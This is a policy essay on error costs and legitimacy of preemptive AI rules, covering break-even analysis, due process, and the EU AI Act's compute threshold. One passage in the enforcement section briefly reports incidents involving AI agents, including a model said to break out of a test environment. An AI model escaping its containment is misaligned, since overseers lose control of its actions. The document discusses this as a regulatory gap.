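# Legitimacy and error costs of proxy triggers for preemptive AI restrictions

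## What a proxy trigger is and how its errors are counted

A proxy trigger is a measurable feature that sets off a legal duty or restriction because lawmakers think it is associated with danger, though it is not the danger itself. For example, legislators want to keep reckless drivers off the road but cannot observe recklessness in advance, so they set a minimum driving age. This rule excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully and still allows some reckless forty-year-olds to drive.

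Some of the rules governments have begun to impose on artificial intelligence (AI) apply before a model has harmed anyone. The trigger is the amount of computation used to train the model, its score on a test of dangerous skills, or the identity of the company that built it. People complain that such rules mistakenly burden harmless models or let dangerous ones through. They also question the rules' legitimacy, meaning whether the state had the authority to impose the restriction, gave its reasons, and let the affected company respond. A trigger can meet either standard, accuracy or legitimacy, without meeting the other.

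### Why a state acts before harm

The law usually responds to harm after it happens. The victim sues, a court awards damages, and the prospect of paying makes other people careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability controls a risk better than regulation: how much the authority knows about the risk compared with private parties, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge usually favours liability, since a company tends to understand its own product better than an official does. Regulation is favoured when the injurer couldn't pay for the harm or has a good chance of escaping suit.

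For the largest harms, the main problem with liability is that the injurer cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, but the firm can never lose more than its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million. However strict the courts are, the threat of damages will not make it spend $5 million on a precaution that would remove the risk.

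In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard or impossible to reverse, or when it arrives too fast for a remedy to matter, as with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They add that developers pay first for rules made in advance and usually pass the cost on to consumers, while victims, who may have no lawyer, bear the harm from waiting. The drawback they identify is that prevention requires prediction, and rules built on prediction risk being too broad for a technology with so many uses.

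Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) presents a formal model in which regulation alone fails to reduce risk to the right level because the regulator does not know enough about it, and liability alone fails because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Using both is generally better. The regulator's ignorance is why a proxy is needed. An official who could tell which AI models were dangerous would restrict only those.

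### The stand-ins for danger

AI law and policy rely mainly on three features. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's presumption starts at 10^25 FLOP, and California's threshold is 10^26. A capability threshold is a level of performance on dangerous tasks, such as finding flaws in software, at which stronger safeguards or duties begin. Developer identity attaches the duty to a company instead of a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends this approach for the large developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability.

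These triggers vary a good deal in how directly they measure the danger. American law caps lead in children's products at 100 parts per million, and lead itself poisons children. A threshold of ten septillion arithmetic operations matters only because models that take more computation to train tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect proxies and list three practical properties that matter in choosing one: when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can test capabilities only once it has a model, and it learns the effects on the public only after release. The measures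 closest to the harm therefore tend to become available too late for some of the duties a legislature might want to attach to them. Training compute is known early, but it does not measure how a developer distributes a model or what people do with it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators who use it at all should use it as an easy first filter to pick out cases that deserve a closer look.

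### Four outcomes and a break-even rule

A trigger can have four outcomes when applied to a model. It may catch a dangerous model (a true positive) or a harmless one (a false positive), and it may miss a dangerous model (a false negative) or leave a harmless one alone (a true negative). In an invented example, 4 of 200 models are dangerous, and the trigger catches 3 of them along with 27 harmless ones.

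| | Dangerous | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Not caught | 1 | 169 | 170 |
| All | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The base rate, the share of dangerous cases among all cases to which the trigger applies, is 4 in 200, or 2%. Precision, the share of caught cases that are dangerous, is 3 in 30, or 10%. Both are easy to confuse with the trigger's hit rate, which is much higher, at 75%. An official who knows only that a model has set off the trigger should put the chance of danger at 10%.

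Is 10% enough to justify a restriction? That depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a given model is dangerous, B the cost of restricting a harmless model, and L the loss that the restriction averts when the model is dangerous. Restricting the model costs (1 − p) × B on average, because the burden is wasted whenever the model turns out to be harmless. Leaving it alone costs p × L on average. Restriction is the cheaper course when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

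p > B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how sure a physician must be of a disease before treating it. They derived two thresholds, between which the physician should order another test. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns illustrative losses to four outcomes: 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for one that doctors detect and treat, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for correctly doing nothing. Here L is 95 − 15 = 80, because treatment does not eliminate the loss from being ill, and the break-even probability is 5/(5 + 80), just under 6%. Likewise, L for a restriction is always the harm without it minus the harm and expense that remain with it.

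If L is $1 billion in the 200-model example, a duty to disclose safety information, which costs $2 million per model, breaks even at a precision of 2/1,002, or about 0.2%. A ban on release, which costs $300 million per model, breaks even at 300/1,300, or about 23%. The trigger's precision is 10%, so it justifies the disclosure duty but not the ban. Either measure averts $3 billion of loss, but the total cost for the 27 harmless models is $54 million under the disclosure duty and $8.1 billion under the ban.

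The example's most questionable assumption is that disclosure averts the whole $1 billion loss, when disclosure prevents harm only if somebody reads the document and acts on it. The duty can be justified on a much more pessimistic assumption. At 10% precision, it is worth its cost if it averts at least $18 million per dangerous model, which means a chance of just under 2% of preventing the disaster. But if disclosure worked perfectly, the trigger would be unnecessary. Of the 170 models that the trigger does not catch, one is dangerous, or about 0.6%, which also exceeds the break-even point of 0.2%, so the state should impose the duty on all 200 developers. If disclosure averts only a tenth of the loss, the break-even point rises to about 2%. The trigger is then useful, because the models it catches are above that point and the rest are below it.

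The example also assumes a known base rate. Suppose the trigger is exactly as accurate as before, but the 4 dangerous models are among 2,000 instead of 200. It still catches 3 of them, but it also catches about 275 harmless ones, so precision falls to roughly 1%. For a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record from which to calculate the base rate, so estimates of precision depend on a guess. The example also leaves out gaming, which means changing what is measured, without changing the danger, to stay outside a rule. If one of the three dangerous developers lowers its measured value to just below the threshold, precision drops from 10% to about 7%, and the harmless developers who did not do the same still bear the rule's burden.

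A legislature can respond by moving the line. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto 2025) uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to tell a signal from noise, to work out where it should go. The best line is the score that a dangerous model is k times as likely to get as a harmless one, where k is the ratio of harmless to dangerous models multiplied by B/L. In the example there are 49 harmless models for each dangerous one, so k is 49 × 0.3, or about 15, for the ban and about 0.1 for the disclosure duty. Suppose a stricter line caught 2 dangerous models and only 3 harmless ones. Precision would be 40%, and the ban would cost $900 million to avert $2 billion, though two dangerous models would now escape it. A statute that uses one line for several duties with very different costs can set the best line for at most one of them.

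The answer is most sensitive to L.

| Loss averted per dangerous model | Disclosure duty ($2 million) breaks even at | Release ban ($300 million) breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| $18 million | 10% | 94% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 23% |
| $2.7 billion | 0.07% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0002% | 0.03% |

If the loss would be $1 trillion, the ban is worth imposing both on the models the trigger caught and on the 170 it did not, so the trigger is again irrelevant. Even a small probability of a loss that size has a large effect. An official who is 99% sure that the loss would be $1 billion, but sees a 1% chance that it would be $1 trillion, faces an average loss of about $11 billion, which puts the ban's break-even point below 3%. The ban is then worth imposing because of a scenario that the official thinks very unlikely.

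Kaivanto doubts that anyone can credibly estimate these costs for foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie many different products, because their uses are too open-ended. This is a serious objection to using the rule to calculate whether a ban is justified, but a weaker objection to using it backwards, to work out what a ban's supporters must believe. If precision is about 10% and the ban costs $300 million, supporters must believe it averts at least $2.7 billion in harm per dangerous model. People can debate whether that belief is reasonable without knowing the true figure.

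### Rules, standards and the cases that do not fit

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), described a rule as a generalisation that stands in for its purpose. For example, a restaurant bans dogs because dogs annoy the customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it shuts out quiet, well-trained dogs (false positives), and under-inclusive because it admits shouting children (false negatives). Schauer also argued that a rule counts as a rule only if people follow it even in cases that do not fit its purpose. A doorman who lets in every dog he judges to be quiet is applying the purpose directly, and customers can no longer predict what he will do.

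Instead of drawing a line at 10^25, a legislature could enact a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care before releasing a powerful model, and leave courts to work out what it requires. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule is usually the better investment for conduct that happens often. Because there are few frontier models, this reasoning favours a standard. However, the irreversibility of the harm favours a rule, because a court that interprets a standard after a catastrophe is too late to guide the people who caused it.

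Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is set from how complex it is, so an AI trigger set in advance need not be crude. Legislators can combine compute with test results, exempt models with a narrow purpose, or add a second review by a panel of scientists. Each refinement makes the rule track the danger more closely but takes more work to draft and check. When a single number catches the wrong models, its critics have shown that the number is too simple, but not yet that the state should give up on rules.

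### Which mistake is worse

American antitrust specialists have argued over the two kinds of error for forty years. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook argued that courts should worry more about false positives. He reasoned that if a court wrongly tolerates a monopoly, high profits attract rivals who wear it down, whereas a ruling that wrongly condemns a useful business practice stands as precedent and leads firms everywhere to abandon the practice. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, describe how deeply the Supreme Court has incorporated this proposition into the law. In terms of the break-even rule, Easterbrook thought B was large and lasting and L was small and shrinking, so he wanted a good deal of proof before anyone intervened.

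Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, accepts that decision-makers should weigh the cost of errors but rejects Easterbrook's assumptions about those costs. Hovenkamp argues that empirical economists have found imperfect competition to be far more common than the older theory allowed, so monopolies do not reliably erode. As a result, a method that sounded neutral became biased against enforcement. Hovenkamp adds that the framework survives today mainly because it suits firms with high margins. That may well be true, but the empirical finding is what undermines Easterbrook's argument.

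For AI, the dispute depends on two factual questions, whether missed dangers correct themselves and whether mistaken restrictions persist. Missed dangers can sometimes be corrected, because a developer that serves a model from its own computers can patch or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded. Mistaken restrictions may persist if a legislature writes a number into a statute and doesn't revisit it. Bommasani and colleagues urge policymakers to keep the ability to change both a threshold's value and the metric itself. An expiry date similarly lowers B by capping how long a mistaken burden can last.

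People who worry more about missed dangers than false alarms usually appeal to the precautionary principle, of which Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions. The best-known, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Because this weak version considers cost, it is consistent with the break-even rule, under which officials should act on a low p when L is large. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 is stronger because it leaves out cost and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. An even stronger version, from 2002, would forbid a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto notes that this standard of proof is higher than any criminal court demands.

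That last version sets the break-even probability at zero, so any possibility of serious harm justifies a restriction, regardless of base rates, precision or the harm the restriction does. Kaivanto finds the opposite extreme in the most combative statements of the "innovation principle", which would not let speculative concerns block concrete benefits. Neither position needs a proxy trigger, since the first would restrict every model that might be dangerous and the second would restrict almost none. Under Kaivanto's own model, an innovation gets a red light when wrongly stopping it would do little harm compared with wrongly allowing it, and a green light in the opposite case. In between, it gets an amber light, and the state waits and monitors, which is similar to the doctor's extra test.

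Strong precaution has a better argument than its critics tend to allow. The developer has the model, the test results and the engineers, so it can often prove safety for less money than the state would need to prove danger. A law can use that advantage without demanding certainty by setting a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that holds unless the affected party proves otherwise. Suppose that, under the release ban that failed at 10% precision, each caught developer spends $5 million trying to show that its model is harmless. If 20 of the 27 harmless models are cleared and no dangerous one is, the ban's cost falls from $8.1 billion to about $2.2 billion, which is less than the loss it averts. If one dangerous model is also cleared, the loss averted drops to $2 billion and the ban fails again. The ban's success therefore depends on how well the people who hear the rebuttals can tell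 harmless models from dangerous ones.

### Four tests of legitimacy

The arithmetic determines whether a restriction does more good than harm to society as a whole. A company restricted because of a false positive can fairly ask for more than a net benefit to society. Four tests cover most of these further demands, and they apply to any kind of trigger.

A law must first give the official this power over this kind of target. American courts set aside agency action that exceeds what the statute allows, even if the action is sensible. The state must also publish its criteria and give its reasons, so that a company can tell beforehand whether the rule will cover it and learn afterwards why it did. Officials sometimes object, sometimes rightly, that publishing the criteria helps companies game them. That is a reason to keep particular test questions secret, but hardly a reason to refuse to tell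 a company the case against it.

The burden must also be proportionate to the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as the mark of well-designed regulation and note that the United States and 29 other governments endorsed a proportionate approach in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Under the break-even rule, the heaviest burden that a given level of evidence supports is L × p/(1 − p). With 10% precision (p) and $1 billion at stake (L), that is about $111 million per model. To justify a heavier burden, an official needs better evidence or a convincing argument that the stakes are higher.

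The remaining test is whether those restricted can contest the restriction before someone independent, either beforehand or soon afterwards. Fair procedure of this kind is usually called due process, and the leading American case on how much of it the Constitution requires is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He wrote back that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. It stopped the benefits anyway, and he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

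In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court held that due process did not require a hearing before disability benefits were cut off. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken deprivation under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of any extra safeguard; and the government's interest, including the money and effort the safeguard would require. Eldridge's interest was substantial, since a final decision after a hearing took more than a year, but claimants who eventually won received full back pay, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. The risk of error seemed modest to the Court because doctors' written reports settled most cases and claimants could see their whole file. Hearings on demand would have been expensive. Justice Brennan's dissent illustrates the harm a false positive can do. He pointed out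 that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

The three factors resemble the error-cost calculation, applied to procedure: another safeguard is worth adding if the mistaken harm it prevents outweighs the burden of providing it. Courts do not calculate this, and the reversal rates cited in the opinion are a good reason to be cautious about trying. The parties cited rates, ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, at which officials had reversed earlier decisions. The highest counted only reconsidered decisions that claimants then appealed, while the lowest was an overall rate. People who appeal are not a random sample of those affected by a rule, so a high reversal rate among them is compatible with a low overall error rate. A low overall reversal rate, in turn, may mean only that few people appealed. The Court treated the figures as relevant but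 not controlling.

The Court required notice of the case and an opportunity to meet it, and American law reserves even that for decisions about particular parties. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court held that a Denver property owner had no constitutional right to a hearing before the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city. A developer whose model exceeds a statutory compute threshold is in much the same position. It may dispute the measurement, but it cannot demand a hearing on where the legislature set the threshold. A designation, by contrast, is an official decision that places a named company, model or person under a restriction. If it takes away liberty or property, the three factors of *Mathews* apply, and the official owes the target notice and a chance to answer.

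## The European Union's presumption at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act classifies some of these as models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office.

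### Capability measured against the leaders

Article 51 of the Act puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, and capability for danger. Researchers can test whether compute predicts capability, but legislators settled the link between capability and danger by definition.

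The definition is also relative. A model that had high-impact capabilities in 2023 may lack them in 2026 without having changed, because the most advanced models have improved. The Commission accepts this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding account of how it will apply the chapter, and declines to tie the term to any fixed level. Yet some dangers do not depend on how a model compares with others. A model that can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers is no less dangerous to the hospital after a rival releases a better one. Whether 10^25 is now too low or too high depends largely on which kind of danger the class is meant to address.

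Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks, "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, and the Commission decides when that is. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 to simplify the Act, did not change the threshold.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because any later training it does on the model counts towards the total. The notification gives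 the figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider reached it.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite meeting the compute threshold. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays classified as having systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, these include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Commission can also designate a model that its provider failed to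 report as required, and can fine the provider.

| | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Model designated under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Provider notifies | Commission decides |
| Who must supply the evidence | Provider, to leave the class | Commission, to put the model in it |
| Duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Later way out under Article 52 | None stated | Reassessment after six months, for new reasons |

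The last row shows an odd difference in treatment. A designated provider can ask for reassessment every six months if it gives detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider that fell under the presumption and failed to rebut it, although its model is just as likely to fall behind the leaders.

### The duties and their enforcement

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Unless the model is released as open source, the provider must also keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on the model. The Act removes this exemption for models in the systemic-risk class. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout each model's life, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.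 The simplest way for providers to demonstrate compliance is to follow an approved code of practice.

None of these duties forbids a release, so a false positive burdens a company with testing, security work and paperwork, and the break-even rule requires much weaker evidence for that burden than for a ban. But *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

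The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 providers and that the Commission had not published the full list. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, described this threat as new in connection with actual incidents.

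Those incidents exposed a gap that changing the compute threshold would not close. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model that breaks out of a test environment may fall under this exclusion, so 虎嗅网 considers it debatable whether the duties apply. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by counting a model's lifecycle from the main training run and by treating internal use as a market release if it is essential to a service for outsiders. It remains unclear whether the duties cover a model that a company is still testing and does not plan to sell. The European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

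### How to count operations

For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trains the model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

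Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A model of the same size would have reached the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens.

A provider can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in a worked example for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is slightly above 10^25.

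The harder question is what to include. The Commission's guidelines start from a broad principle, that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and then make exceptions:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and all later training by the provider | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
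| Training any existing models whose parameters the provider merged into the new one | Training a larger model from which the new one learned by distillation |
| | Training reward models, which grade another model's answers |
| | Failed experiments that taught only the researchers something |

Some of the exceptions are sensible. If safety tests counted toward the threshold, a developer close to it would have a reason to run fewer of them. The exceptions for distillation and reward models are harder to defend, since both contribute directly to what the finished model can do.

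When one company modifies another's model, the Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the test becomes a third of 10^25. The Commission reasons that training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model, so a relative test treats large and small models alike. But the test gives strange results for the largest models. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 without becoming a provider, although a new model trained from scratch with that much compute would exceed the 10^25 threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test.

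### The case for compute as a first filter

Like Bommasani and colleagues, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* for using compute as a first filter. They consider it an imperfect proxy for risk but a better filter than any other proposed metric, partly because it correlates with capability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of the same name for the Commission's research centre, add that compute tracks cost, so a threshold applies to companies with the money to comply.

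The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula above, found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as a power of the compute used to train it. The exponent was about −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the error by about 11%. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, and lower prediction error tended to bring better performance on practical tasks. The laws do not predict how much compute it takes for a particular skill, including a dangerous one, to appear.

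Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, has some evidence of how closely training compute is linked to capability. Many developers do not disclose their compute, so Epoch's researchers estimate it from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^26, but not to reliably place models near the 10^25 threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which would put it among the models that the Act presumes to be risky.

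### Why compute and capability drift apart

Four developments have weakened the link between training compute and capability since legislators agreed the Act in December 2023. The simplest is algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 three years later. Leaving that later model below the threshold may not be an error under the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, because those would be far ahead by then. It would be an error for anyone worried about an absolute level of capability, and regulators would have to lower the threshold to cover the model.

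Reasoning training is a bigger problem for the threshold. In this later stage, the developer rewards a model for solving problems step by step, and each operation tends to add far more capability than further basic training would. In a 2025 essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training likely used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's basic training, though some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. The Chinese developer DeepSeek raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% with reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as the model's basic training.

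Both fractions are below a third. A company that did the same to somebody else's model could change the model's abilities dramatically without becoming its provider under the Commission's main test. The guidelines call this test indicative and make a significant change in capability or risk the underlying question, so the Commission could still treat the company as the provider. But the threshold is based on an expectation about how much compute a significant change takes, and these two cases are strong evidence against that expectation.

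Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Because the Commission's rules don't count the compute used to train the teacher, a student can fall well below the threshold while having much of the capability of a model above it. This is less alarming if the teacher is also on the EU market, because its provider must then evaluate and secure it, than if the teacher never leaves the company.

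The last development is computation at the time of use. A model that tries a problem a thousand times and keeps the best answer can outperform a larger one that answers once. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a system that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. Ansari surveyed the EU Act, the revoked American executive order on AI and the emerging British code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to this kind of computation. Tools such as web search and coding environments also add capability without any training.

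All four are ordinary engineering practices, which makes gaming hard to identify. A developer may distil a model because small models are cheaper to run, and an official who sees a figure just under 10^25 cannot tell whether the developer was saving money or avoiding the threshold. The broad counting principle and the requirement to document assumptions help. Erben and colleagues also discuss comparing the two methods of estimation, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

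In a well-known 2024 critique, Sara Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted, in Ansari's summary, because they ignore gains at the time of use and assume a stable relationship between compute and risk that the evidence does not support. Heim and Koessler would agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they defend its use as a filter. Their defence works well for false positives, because a closer look can clear a harmless model with modest effort. It works much less well for false negatives, because nobody looks closely at a model that the filter lets through. Three of the four developments above also make false negatives more common, even by the Act's relative standard.

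The Act puts any model with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk class, whatever its compute, and Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission. But until the Commission adopts its own benchmarks, its guidelines apply this duty only to models that cross the compute threshold or result from a large enough modification of a model already in the class. To find other models worth designating, the Commission depends on its scientific panel, its complaint and whistleblower channels, and a small staff.

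The threshold should continue to catch the leading developers, who are the most likely to produce something new and dangerous and are still well above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI expects the strongest capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. The threshold is weaker at catching followers, who match last year's frontier models with a fraction of the compute.

### How many models are over the line

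The Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a handful of companies developed models above the threshold. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models worldwide at or above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were probably below but could not rule out. The count does not treat variants of one model separately. It is also uncertain, since Epoch marks only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. Compute may be verifiable in principle, but outsiders without a regulator's powers often have to guess how much a model used.

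Training compute varies widely across the list. Inflection-2 is at the threshold, with 1.0 × 10^25 operations, while xAI's Grok-3 used 46 times as much. Three of the listed models generate video. A video generator can take a lot of compute to train without being able to write malicious code, which makes it a plausible false positive.

The total has almost certainly grown since. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, a group that would be hard to describe as "the most advanced models".

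Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues favour regular reviews, and would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Regulators could aim for that number by setting the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run. When legislators agreed the Act, the threshold was about a fifth of the compute used for Google's newly announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then the largest known run, which Epoch estimates at 5 × 10^25 operations. A fifth of Grok 4's compute would put the threshold at 10^26, and a tenth would lower it to 5 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on Epoch's 2025 list with a numerical estimate, six reach that lower level, and up to eight more might.

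Under indexing, one company's enormous training run would release its rivals from their duties, though their models had become no safer. Developers planning a run also could not know where the threshold would be when they finished. A published schedule of increases would solve the second problem but not the first, and an official who cares about absolute danger has little reason to accept either indexing or a schedule. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects to single-number thresholds altogether, arguing that they abandon the Act's original technological neutrality.

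A mixed rule would suit the evidence better. The Commission could raise the compute threshold so that it again covers only the leading models, and use its power to add benchmarks to cover smaller models that reach a specified level of dangerous capability. Raising the threshold alone would reduce false positives but not false negatives.

### Whether rebuttal protects anyone

A rebuttal should correct the false positives that a crude compute threshold produces. The Commission invites providers to support a rebuttal with substantial evidence: actual or forecast benchmark results, along with the model's architecture, size, training data, methods and expected use of tools. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

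A provider cannot leave the systemic-risk class by showing that it has made its model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing that risk, not as proof that it is absent. This is reasonable, since safeguards can fail and somebody must keep checking them. In practice, though, a provider has to argue that its model is weaker than the leading ones, which few companies will want to put in writing about a flagship product.

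Timing makes the presumption harder to rebut. The provider presents its case with the notification, which may be due before training has begun, so its best evidence may be a forecast. Article 52 offers no obvious occasion to use real test results when they come later. The provider must carry out the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers its arguments, whereas George Eldridge kept his disability benefits until the agency had considered his reply. Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision, and a successful rebuttal ends the duties only from the day the provider learns the result.

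The procedure is otherwise fair. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. But the Commission also wrote the guidelines and enforces the duties. Only the EU courts can review its decision independently. They can annul it, but bringing a case does not in itself suspend it.

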